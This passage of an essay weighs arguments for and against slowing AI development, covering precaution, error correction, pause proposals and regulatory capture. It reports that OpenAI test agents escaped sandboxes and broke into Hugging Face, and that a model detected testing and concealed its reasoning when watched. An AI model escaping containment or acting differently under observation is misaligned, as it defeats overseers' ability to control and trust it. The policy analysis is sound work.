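Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing about a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts this version but rejects the strong one, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects that the strong version forbids "inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because each of these carries some risk.

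Suppose a new virus is likely to kill 2,000 people next year in a country of ten million. A company has given a vaccine to 30,000 volunteers, and none has suffered serious harm. That does not prove it safe. If the true rate of serious harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n volunteers is

(1 − p)^n

which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a rate of one in 10,000 would still be compatible with the trial, and at that rate vaccinating everyone would seriously harm 1,000 people. The strong principle forbids approval.

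The rule also forbids refusing the vaccine, because the government can't show that leaving people unvaccinated is safe. Vaccinating only the quarter of the population over 60 breaks the rule too, because it may seriously harm 250 of them and leaves everyone else exposed. So does waiting for a trial with 300,000 volunteers, which would bring the highest plausible rate of serious harm down to one in 100,000, because people would die of the virus during the trial.

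To choose, the government has to compare the risks, and here the vaccine looks like much the better choice. In practice, people who claim to follow the strong principle avoid the paralysis by overlooking the risks of going without the new thing, as often happens in environmental reviews. Sunstein's objection is decisive against the strong rule, but few longtermists rely on that rule. Someone who wants to limit AI because she thinks the danger outweighs the benefits has already made the comparison. Sunstein himself later defended a narrower form of precaution against catastrophes.

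Max More, a philosopher who led the extropians, proposed a replacement for the precautionary principle in *The Proactionary Principle* (2004). He starts from people's freedom to innovate, which he calls "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". He argues that anyone who proposes a restriction should judge the risks by science rather than popular fears, and should count the losses it would cause, including lost opportunities. The Extropy Institute's fuller text also recommends setting a date to review each decision, which would work as well for a temporary pause in AI development as for permission to proceed.

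More's rules for ranking threats are harder to apply to AI. He gives priority to immediate threats over distant ones, more certain threats over less certain ones, and irreversible effects over temporary ones. Extinction through AI would be irreversible, but it is uncertain, and many people think it is distant. He also recommends choosing the measure with the highest expected value, which is close to what longtermists do and requires figures that Popper's followers say nobody has.

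### Errors that nobody survives

In 1999 an eighteen-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The Food and Drug Administration halted the university's trials, and some critics think the reaction set the field back by years. His death was a terrible loss, but other researchers were still there to learn from it, and many switched to a gentler kind of virus for carrying genes into the body. Patients now receive gene therapies that work.

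The main reply to Deutsch and Wildavsky is Ord's point that an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Suppose people have to make twenty mistakes with a technology before they can use it safely, and that each mistake has the same chance q of killing everyone. Then

chance of surviving the lessons = (1 − q)^20

If q is one in 1,000, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving to benefit from what it learns. If q is 1%, the chance is 82%, and if q is 10%, it is only 12%. Learning faster improves these odds. If people needed to make only ten mistakes to learn what they need, at a 1% risk each, the chance would rise from 82% to 90%. But when a single mistake is dangerous enough, preventing it matters more than learning from it quickly.

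A good record so far is also weak evidence that no mistake could kill everyone, because if one had, nobody would be left to examine the record.

Wildavsky accepted that correcting errors quickly would not always be enough. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagine a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. They write that people would then have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Ten years later Wildavsky still agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so the disagreement with longtermists is mostly about which dangers call for prevention.

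An accelerationist may worry that the exception will end up covering almost every invention, since anyone can claim that a new one might end the world. It helps to ask how far the damage could spread and whether people could stop it. An explosion in a coal mine is confined to the mine, while a contagious virus can spread beyond the laboratory, though people can sometimes contain it. With AI, the answer depends on whether a system could copy itself across computer networks and resist attempts to shut it down, which the two sides dispute.

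### Do small failures come first?

Accelerationists can accept all this and still expect a series of smaller accidents before any fatal one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as fast as possible. If it took the order literally, it might run red lights or steal the paperclips. They argue that its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory, because companies trust a system with important work only after it has done less important work well.

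Most machines become safe as people correct their errors, but this approach assumes that a dangerous system will misbehave while the stakes are low. Bostrom raises the same worry about safety tests, since a system might behave well only while people were testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that testers can examine the system's insides. Relying on correction also assumes that abilities grow gradually. Derek Thompson, the co-author of *Abundance*, worries about AI that improves itself, which would have no precedent. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

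Even clear warnings do no good if people ignore them. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had found damage to booster rocket seals after earlier flights. Because those flights had landed safely, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable.

People do sometimes pay attention to accidents. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recalls the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a Cornell student released to measure the size of the early internet. Because of a bug, it overwhelmed about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The American government soon paid for a centre to coordinate responses to such attacks. The article suggests that we should welcome accidents of this kind as preparation for deliberate attacks. Such accidents did not prepare people very well, since later worms caused billions of dollars of damage, but the internet survived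 those worms too.

The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. If he is right, nobody can prevent every failure, which favours resilience. But Perrow concluded that societies should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because their inevitable accidents could be too terrible.

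### The summer of 2026

OpenAI was testing AI agents in July 2026 when they escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a program that takes a series of steps towards a goal with little human help. Companies disclosed other incidents over the following weeks. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

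Those who favor correcting errors quickly can cite a good deal of evidence. Nobody died, outside investigators examined the events, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and promised a system for disclosing such incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, say the agents were still "far from causing serious harm" and were bad at hiding their traces. They think the events support their view that problems become visible early.

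Those who favor prevention can point to how late the correction came. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* reports that agents in an earlier training run had reached the internet within two weeks, and that staff noticed them only when they crashed a server. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. The agents got into its systems in about five days, but OpenAI took about two months to understand everything that had happened, and needed Hugging Face's own disclosure to do so.

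The early trouble was visible, but for a while nobody was looking. Agents had also attacked another software service before they reached Hugging Face, and the public learned of it only in September. If the damage had been the kind that keeps growing, two months would have been far too long.

None of this shows that people can't control such systems. Many security specialists blame OpenAI for neglecting ordinary precautions, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the attack. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats the agents as people and hides other important issues. But a company's failure to prevent an avoidable accident does not support relying on companies to correct themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had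 paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a product's release.

### Many defences or one barrier?

Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer resilience, by which they mean acting before harm occurs so that people can limit the damage when it does. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a thief from an advertiser. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training work against both human and AI-written fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would make these the main defences.

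The alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would be hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread, and that one leaked model could defeat it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. If so, restrictions would delay the spread of powerful AI only briefly, and governments should use that time to protect hospitals, power grids and schools.

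They admit that governments rarely build resilience because it requires legislators, agencies and thousands of organisations to do their separate parts well, and the American government is bad at that kind of coordination. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. This is a weakness in their proposal, since resilience measures protect people only if they are put in place.

"AI as Normal Technology" mostly recommends measures that would be useful whatever AI turns out to be like, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. It treats a few others separately, such as encouraging competition through freely downloadable models, because they would help with ordinary AI but might make a superintelligence harder to control. It still recommends pursuing these, but cautiously and with readiness to change course.

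But a government can reverse some of these measures more easily than others. It can repeal a subsidy or close an agency, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied to their own computers. If that model turned out to be dangerous, nobody could undo the mistake, even though the policy was meant to help society recover from mistakes.

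## Could slowing down itself endanger the future?

Some critics argue that slowing down could itself do permanent harm. They say it could leave humanity stuck with dangerous technology, or lead to a sudden leap in AI when a pause ends. It could also let less careful developers get ahead, give too much power to whoever enforces it, or leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. If these critics are right, longtermists have as much reason as accelerationists to oppose a slowdown.

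### Stuck on the cliff

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares humanity to someone climbing a sheer cliff without a rope. She might fall if she keeps climbing, but if she stays where she is, she will tire and fall. If technology had stopped improving in the 1920s, people would have had to keep burning coal and oil because they had no reactors or solar panels to replace them. If it stopped now, people might be able to engineer viruses but not defend against them.

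Progress could stall without anyone deciding to stop it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Meanwhile, in more than half of all countries, women have too few children to keep the population steady. AI systems could do some of the work of the scientists a shrinking population would lack, so a permanent ban might rule out the best remedy. A pause of a year or two would do so only if investors left and did not return, causing a long slump, as wolajacy fears.

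Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar argument with a model. They suppose that each level of technology brings its own yearly risk of catastrophe. If the risk stays constant during a stage,

chance of surviving the stage = e^(−yearly risk × years spent in it)

Suppose a dangerous stage of development carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. If people take a hundred years to get through it, their chance of surviving is about 90%. At twice the speed the chance is about 95%, and at half the speed it is about 82%. If they stop permanently partway through, they have about a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Returning the world to its 1924 state would not help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

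This argument for speed works only if later stages are safer. If they are not, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and going faster can bring it sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner, like Jones, expect people to give up more income for safety as they get richer, which could make later stages safer. They expect the yearly risk to rise at first as dangerous technologies arrive, then fall once people are rich enough to pay for protection. Pollution has followed a similar path in many rich countries, and economists call this shape a Kuznets curve.

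*Existential Risk and Growth*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, simulates existential risk from 1949 onward. In the simulation, the yearly risk has reached about 0.1% by the present and begins to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Aschenbrenner and Trammell chose some of the inputs to make the illustration clear, so the 65% is not a forecast. Aschenbrenner wrote more boldly in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

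### When faster isn't safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies when all technology speeds up together. In one of their examples, faster growth does not affect how quickly safety measures improve, and speeding up everything else lowers the chance of survival to zero. They also say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may well work better than changing the speed of all technology. Pausing only the most capable AI while medicine and clean energy advance is therefore very different from the stagnation in their model.

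The result can also fail when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose that working twice as fast multiplies the yearly risk by r. People spend half as long on the work, so if the risks are small,

total risk at double speed ≈ (r / 2) × total risk at normal speed

If doubling the speed of research doubles the yearly risk (r = 2), the total risk stays the same. If it triples the yearly risk (r = 3), because hurried researchers check less, the total risk rises by half. If new experiments are the only danger, stopping for good is safest, since nobody then carries out the worst ones. Many longtermists think of superintelligence as this kind of danger, so the cliff gives them little reason to rush to build it.

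Good policy can make speed safer even here, if one safety measure covers many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new viruses protects people no matter how many laboratories are operating, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". However, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026), this rate can be finite, so their model can justify a limit on the growth rate as well as growth itself.

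The fall in risk also depends on somebody choosing sensible safety policies. A commenter on the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that governments may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that the danger from an AI race depends on market structure and institutions as well as technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if AI systems come to make the decisions, people may lock in the systems' values before anyone realises that growth is adding to the danger, and the systems may then spend too little on safety.

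Even a sensible planner could not avoid a catastrophe if spending all the gains from growth on safety failed to reduce the risk. A catastrophe would also be unavoidable if extra wealth lost its value too slowly (when gamma, Jones's measure of how fast this happens, is 1 or less), because the planner would never give up enough of it. When gamma is below 1, faster growth can bring the catastrophe sooner.

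Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* draws on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and ends by warning that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But the same article reports that Aschenbrenner sees extreme risks in racing through a period when AI rapidly improves itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their model is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since faster growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They add that their paper does not support Andreessen if he is read as opposing serious sacrifices for safety.

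Their figures could even justify a short pause. At 0.1% a year, stopping all technology for one year would lower the 65% chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If a year of safety research cut the danger from AI by anything close to the one point McAleese guessed, the pause would be well worth it. A fifty-year halt would lower the chance of survival by about three points and be much harder to justify.

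### A jump after the pause

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) responds to an open letter calling for a pause. Most such proposals would stop companies from training more capable models but let chipmakers keep improving their chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. Companies could use the whole improvement at once when the pause ended.

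Belrose thinks that nearly all the danger of AI escaping control comes from sudden leaps in capability. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can use well-tested older systems to help check the new one, and they have time to fix the problems they find. After a leap, their most trusted systems might be far less capable than the one they need to check.

The leap would be smaller after a short pause. By her figures, chips improve by about 32% in one year and 74% in two. Better methods would add to these gains. 80,000 Hours cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the computing power.

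But if AI leapt ahead after a short pause, it would probably end up roughly where it would have been without the pause. People would gain time to prepare but lose the chance to learn from the intermediate models. A hospital that needs to repair its software would benefit more from the time, while a researcher trying to find out how more capable systems misbehave may learn more from the intermediate models.

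Belrose also feared that a pause would confine safety researchers to models like GPT-4, which she thought they could already control fairly well. She says the theories they produced before 2020, when they had no general-purpose system to study, have mostly proved useless. Her argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because today's models give researchers plenty to investigate. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers found that Astra, OpenAI's recent model, detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning.

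Governments could avoid a sudden leap by limiting the computing power that a company may use to train one model, then raising the limit slowly. Belrose replies that developers' computing power would still grow faster than it would have without the pause, and that politicians might lift the limits haphazardly. Slowing down without stopping, as supporters of pacing propose, would leave less of a backlog to release. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026), subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", presents this idea in terms that accelerationists might like.

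### If a rival keeps going

If only some countries pause, Belrose expects the researchers who care least about safety to work for companies elsewhere, perhaps remotely. Secret laboratories could rent computers abroad, and other governments might invest heavily to overtake the countries that paused. Most people who make this argument have China in mind, as Andreessen does.

The available evidence suggests that China is close behind. Many of the strongest freely available models are Chinese, and Narayanan and Kapoor place these models only months behind the best ones. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer leads. These judgements mostly concern models the public can use, so they are weak evidence about what companies or governments keep private.

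Following a leader can also be easier than taking the lead. Suppose America is six months ahead and pauses for six months. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they catch up. But if half their speed comes from studying American models, they make only three months' progress, and the pause could last a year before they caught up. American restrictions on chip sales, which began in 2022, may slow them further.

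A pause of the same length will put a developer further behind its rivals as AI does more of the research. 80,000 Hours points out that if OpenAI stopped for a month today, its rivals would gain about a month on it. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, the rival might make several months' progress, at today's pace, in that month. A country that expects to need a pause therefore has a reason to arrange one before research becomes fully automated.

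How much an American lead over China matters depends on whether people can control advanced AI. If they can, it matters a great deal which government has it, and Aschenbrenner fears that China could use it to impose authoritarian rule. But if nobody can control it, a carelessly built American system is as deadly as a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner also says that poor security at American companies could let China steal key advances, in which case American research meant to extend the lead would also help China.

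Some supporters of a pause would answer the whole objection with an international agreement. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, wanted one that covered countries and international corporations. Belrose thinks the economic and military rewards would tempt every country to stay out of such an agreement or cheat on it. When a reader defended a national pause as a temporary step toward stronger international rules, Belrose asked what would happen if those rules never came.

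This objection is strong against a long pause by one country, but weaker against proposals such as Lifland's, which would resume development if China refused to join.

### Who enforces it?

Belrose would oppose a worldwide pause even if governments agreed to one, because she thinks enforcing it would make a permanent global tyranny too likely. Longtermists have to take this objection seriously, since Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes such a tyranny. If a pause lowered the risk from AI by three percentage points but raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by four, it would do more harm than good.

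Enforcement would also become more intrusive over time. At first, inspectors could watch a few enormous data centres. As chips became cheaper and smaller, people could train dangerous models on more ordinary equipment, and inspectors would have to watch far more of it. Enforcement could also lead to war, since Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But a race could also end in the domination that Verdon fears, so the danger of dictatorship is a reason to compare the risk under a pause with the risk under a race, rather than to reject every pause.

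Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has looked for a way to reduce AI's dangers without creating such an authority. His essay *My techno-optimism* responded to Andreessen's manifesto, according to Fortune (2023). Buterin agrees that delaying technology does great harm, but thinks AI is fundamentally different from other inventions and deserves special care. He objected that too many plans on both sides would give a few people "extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained).

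Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and his 2025 update, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, added "democratic". He argues that people live more freely where defence is easier than attack. On the Mongolian steppes, horsemen could come from any direction, so people had to kill or be killed, while islanders were protected by the sea and could live freely and trade.

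Buterin wants inventions that make the world easier to defend. He would speed up work on vaccines, air filters, secure software and better ways of checking claims online. An air filter can catch a virus whether it was released deliberately, escaped from a laboratory or came from an animal, and using one doesn't require anyone to decide who may be trusted with dangerous knowledge. His programme resembles Bostrom's differential technological development but puts more weight on keeping power dispersed.

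Defensive technology may not be enough. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and defences such as air filters do not stop an AI system that has escaped control. In 2025 Buterin suggested making people who develop or use AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The most powerful AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a weekly permit. Each permit would cover all the chips, so no government could switch off its rivals' computers and keep its own running.

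This answers Belrose's objection better than an ordinary ban with exemptions. But it requires chipmakers everywhere to install the device, and a government that secretly made chips without it would have an enormous advantage during a pause.

### Dangers that don't wait

Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would remain dangerous during a pause in AI. At the 0.1% yearly risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a two-year pause carries a risk of about 0.2%. If existing AI made biological weapons easier to produce and the yearly risk rose to 1%, the two-year risk would be about 2%.

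Bostrom thinks that if death rates change suddenly when very capable AI appears, they are more likely to rise than to fall, because new medicines need long trials while weapons can spread quickly. He therefore prefers a short pause at that stage.

However, a pause adds to these dangers only to the extent that more advanced AI would have reduced them. Such AI might help defenders design vaccines, but attackers might use it to design viruses first. Governments can also use the AI they already have to improve their defences during the pause, as Buterin's programme recommends.

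### Fourteen ways to get it wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. For example, developers might move to less cooperative countries, cheat on a treaty or save up improvements for a sudden leap. An enforcement agency might push the world towards totalitarianism. People would also remain exposed to risks that better AI might have reduced.

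Other risks of slowing down concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. People may also stop believing later warnings if campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens, and no catastrophe follows.

A government could also write rules that slow useful products and burden companies with paperwork without making dangerous systems any safer. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, with less openness and a greater danger that somebody would use AI to seize power.

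Even well-designed rules for slowing AI could have harmful political effects. Drawing attention to AI's importance might intensify the race between countries, and a recession caused by a pause might make people fight harder over what they have. Some campaigners might turn to violence, while AI companies might unite to play down the risks and cut safety researchers' funding.

Finally, a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom compares a government that keeps postponing the launch to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. Even without such procrastination, each new group of leaders might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

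Past pauses have varied in length. Biologists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within about two years, but many countries' bans on human cloning have lasted for decades. Bostrom also admits that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for example by winning more money for safety research.

### What a better pause needs

In the pause Bostrom likes best, the leading company uses up its own lead. This needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, perhaps within months. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to outlast its purpose if it comes from a popular movement that makes superintelligence taboo than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A strict worldwide ban is harder to evade, but if it becomes permanent, development cannot continue anywhere.

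He suggests a smaller agreement for a time when American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centres were idle. This seems the most promising of his options, since neither country would fall behind the other and nobody would need to monitor ordinary computers. It would do little about smaller projects or better methods, so it could not safely last long.

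The best time for a pause is hard to choose. Bostrom favors a late one, when researchers can study a system that is nearly ready for release. But 80,000 Hours warns that once a dangerous model exists, thieves could steal it or it might try to escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A late pause therefore needs strong security in place before the model is built, and companies can start work on that security now without slowing anything else.

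A pause also needs a rule for ending it. If it ends on a fixed date, companies may resume before anyone has solved the problem. If it ends when developers can prove that their systems are safe, it may last for ever, or it may end because a system behaved well only when it recognised that it was being tested. A government could instead let the pause lapse on a set date unless it published evidence for renewal. That would make a permanent ban less likely, but work would sometimes resume while the evidence was still unclear.

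## Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

Officials who write rules for advanced AI need advice from people who build it, and most of those people work for the companies the rules would restrict. Accelerationists expect these companies to shape the rules to keep rivals out. Such regulatory capture has happened before. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly America's main air routes and in 40 years never admitted a new airline to them.

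*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more about it than officials do. Capture can happen without bribery. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it harms the public and resulted from industry influence, so a rule that suits a large company is not necessarily a captured one.

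### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle offered an explanation of how rules that serve a few firms become popular. Some American states had banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they stopped competitors from selling it for a day. Politicians got a respectable reason to pass the laws from the Baptists and money from the bootleggers.

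Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that bootleggers care most about a rule's details. They would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, because they wanted less competition, not less drinking.

Yandle's best example is a 1977 law that made every new coal-fired power station install scrubbers (expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke), even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the companies that mined dirty coal in the eastern states, since power stations now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. A limit on sulphur would have let each station find the cheapest way to meet it. Yandle therefore looks for bootleggers wherever a rule prescribes a method instead of a result, or treats newcomers more strictly than existing firms.

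### One cost and two revenues

A safety rule can favour large firms even if nobody designed it to. Suppose every AI developer has to pay $5 million a year for auditors and record-keeping, whatever its size:

company with $10 billion in revenue: $5 million / $10 billion = 0.05%

start-up with $10 million in revenue: $5 million / $10 million = 50%

The large company would hardly notice the cost, while the start-up would probably close.

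Licences also make companies wait. A start-up with $12 million that spends $1 million a month would use up half its money during a six-month review, while a large company could keep selling its older models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, made this complaint in August about a proposed body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, according to *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article from Freedom Bunker.

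Townhall would rather make companies pay for the harm their products do, because that cost grows with the harm. Liability is easier on start-ups, but partly because they can't pay for a large accident. A company with $12 million that causes $1 billion of damage will go bankrupt and leave its victims with almost nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much less reason to be careful.

Developers of open-weight models feel most exposed to safety rules. They publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Since they usually charge nothing for this, they may have little income to spend on audits. They also can't obey some rules no matter how much they spend, because they can't monitor what people do with the model on their own computers or switch off a copy.

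A Townhall column calls Meta the rival with the most to lose and says its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. It also says Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so Meta could easily afford audits. Meta's difficulty would be that it can't control copies of its open models, which makes their risk really different from that of closed models. A rule that weighs more heavily on open models might therefore protect the public as well as shield OpenAI and Anthropic from competition.

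### From Andreessen to Burry

Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in his June 2023 essay. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from start-ups and open models. He says the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger. But they had been growing for years before the crisis, and several grew during it by buying failing rivals, so their size is weak evidence of the law's effect.

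In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. He also mainly blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sacks answered "go ahead" in a post quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they had a duopoly on the most capable AI, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He objected to suspending antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, and to an approval process that would override product liability. He also objected to letting METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, police companies that weren't at the frontier, since he considered it too close to Anthropic's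 investors and staff. He said that if the two companies made their favourite rules a condition of slowing down, it would look like blackmail and prove that they wanted regulatory capture.

This is a reasonable test of sincerity, and OpenAI has partly met it. It had already paused some training that summer, and The Indian Express quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the work need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. But neither company can slow down alone for long without falling behind the other. Sacks says the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for them "to agree not to build it", but rivals who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, which he says nobody needs to suspend. Asking the government to allow such an agreement is therefore weak evidence of a plot.

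Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the proposal "self-serving", according to Asianet Newsable. He argued that competitors were catching up fast and that a slowdown would help established firms. Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es ‘pura exageración y palabrería’* (2026) reports that Burry also thinks companies preparing to go public profit from seeming to have a product so good that it could be dangerous. He says today's language models aren't AI at all, so there is nothing to slow down.

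Sacks thinks the two companies are far ahead, while Burry thinks others are about to catch them. If Burry is right, the two companies would lose their lead under a slowdown that applied only to them. They would benefit only if the rules also slowed the companies behind them.

The share sales do not settle the matter either. Anthropic filed draft papers for a sale in June, which fits Burry's theory. But Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026, citing safety. Burry suspects that the delay is meant to hide slowing growth, but his theory is hard to refute if it fits both selling shares and not selling them. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S.* points out that Anthropic had been warning about catastrophic risks for years.

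### How companies treated actual bills

A better test of the capture theory is how the leading companies responded when legislators proposed safety rules. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm all opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them it said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, supported the bill. The opposition from most of the leading companies suggests that they did not expect the bill to protect them.

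Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. After the law passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

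SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If those duties cost $5 million a year, they would take less than 1% of each company's revenue. Sacks's complaint about start-ups therefore does not fit this law well. SB 315, an Illinois bill, also exempts small developers.

Exempting small firms can be dangerous, because a small firm can do a lot of damage. In 2018 Congress freed many medium-sized banks from the strictest supervision, after some of them had campaigned for it. Silicon Valley Bank, which was one of the campaigners, collapsed in 2023, and the government had to protect its depositors.

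Other Californian bills concern who checks AI models. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in injury lawsuits. This closely resembles what Sacks fears, because an established company could buy legal protection that a start-up might not be able to afford. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. This could help address doubts about auditors like those Sacks raised about METR, though registration might also reduce the number of auditors and raise their prices.

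### What Europe's privacy law did to small firms

The best evidence on whether well-meant technology rules help large companies comes from the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018 and covers firms of almost every size. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Within a week of the law taking effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share.

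The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The study compares one period with another, so something else might have contributed, but the drop was so sudden that the law is the most likely cause.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, drove out about a third of the apps, and that developers afterwards launched about half as many new ones. Some of the lost apps may have been careless with people's data, which the law was meant to prevent, but the fall in new launches suggests that it also discouraged useful products.

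Exempting small AI developers from a safety law would spare them its direct cost, but customers could still prefer a supplier that seems legally safe, as the websites did. A hospital afraid of lawsuits may insist on a certified model even if the law exempts small developers from certification.

### What the lobbyists ask for

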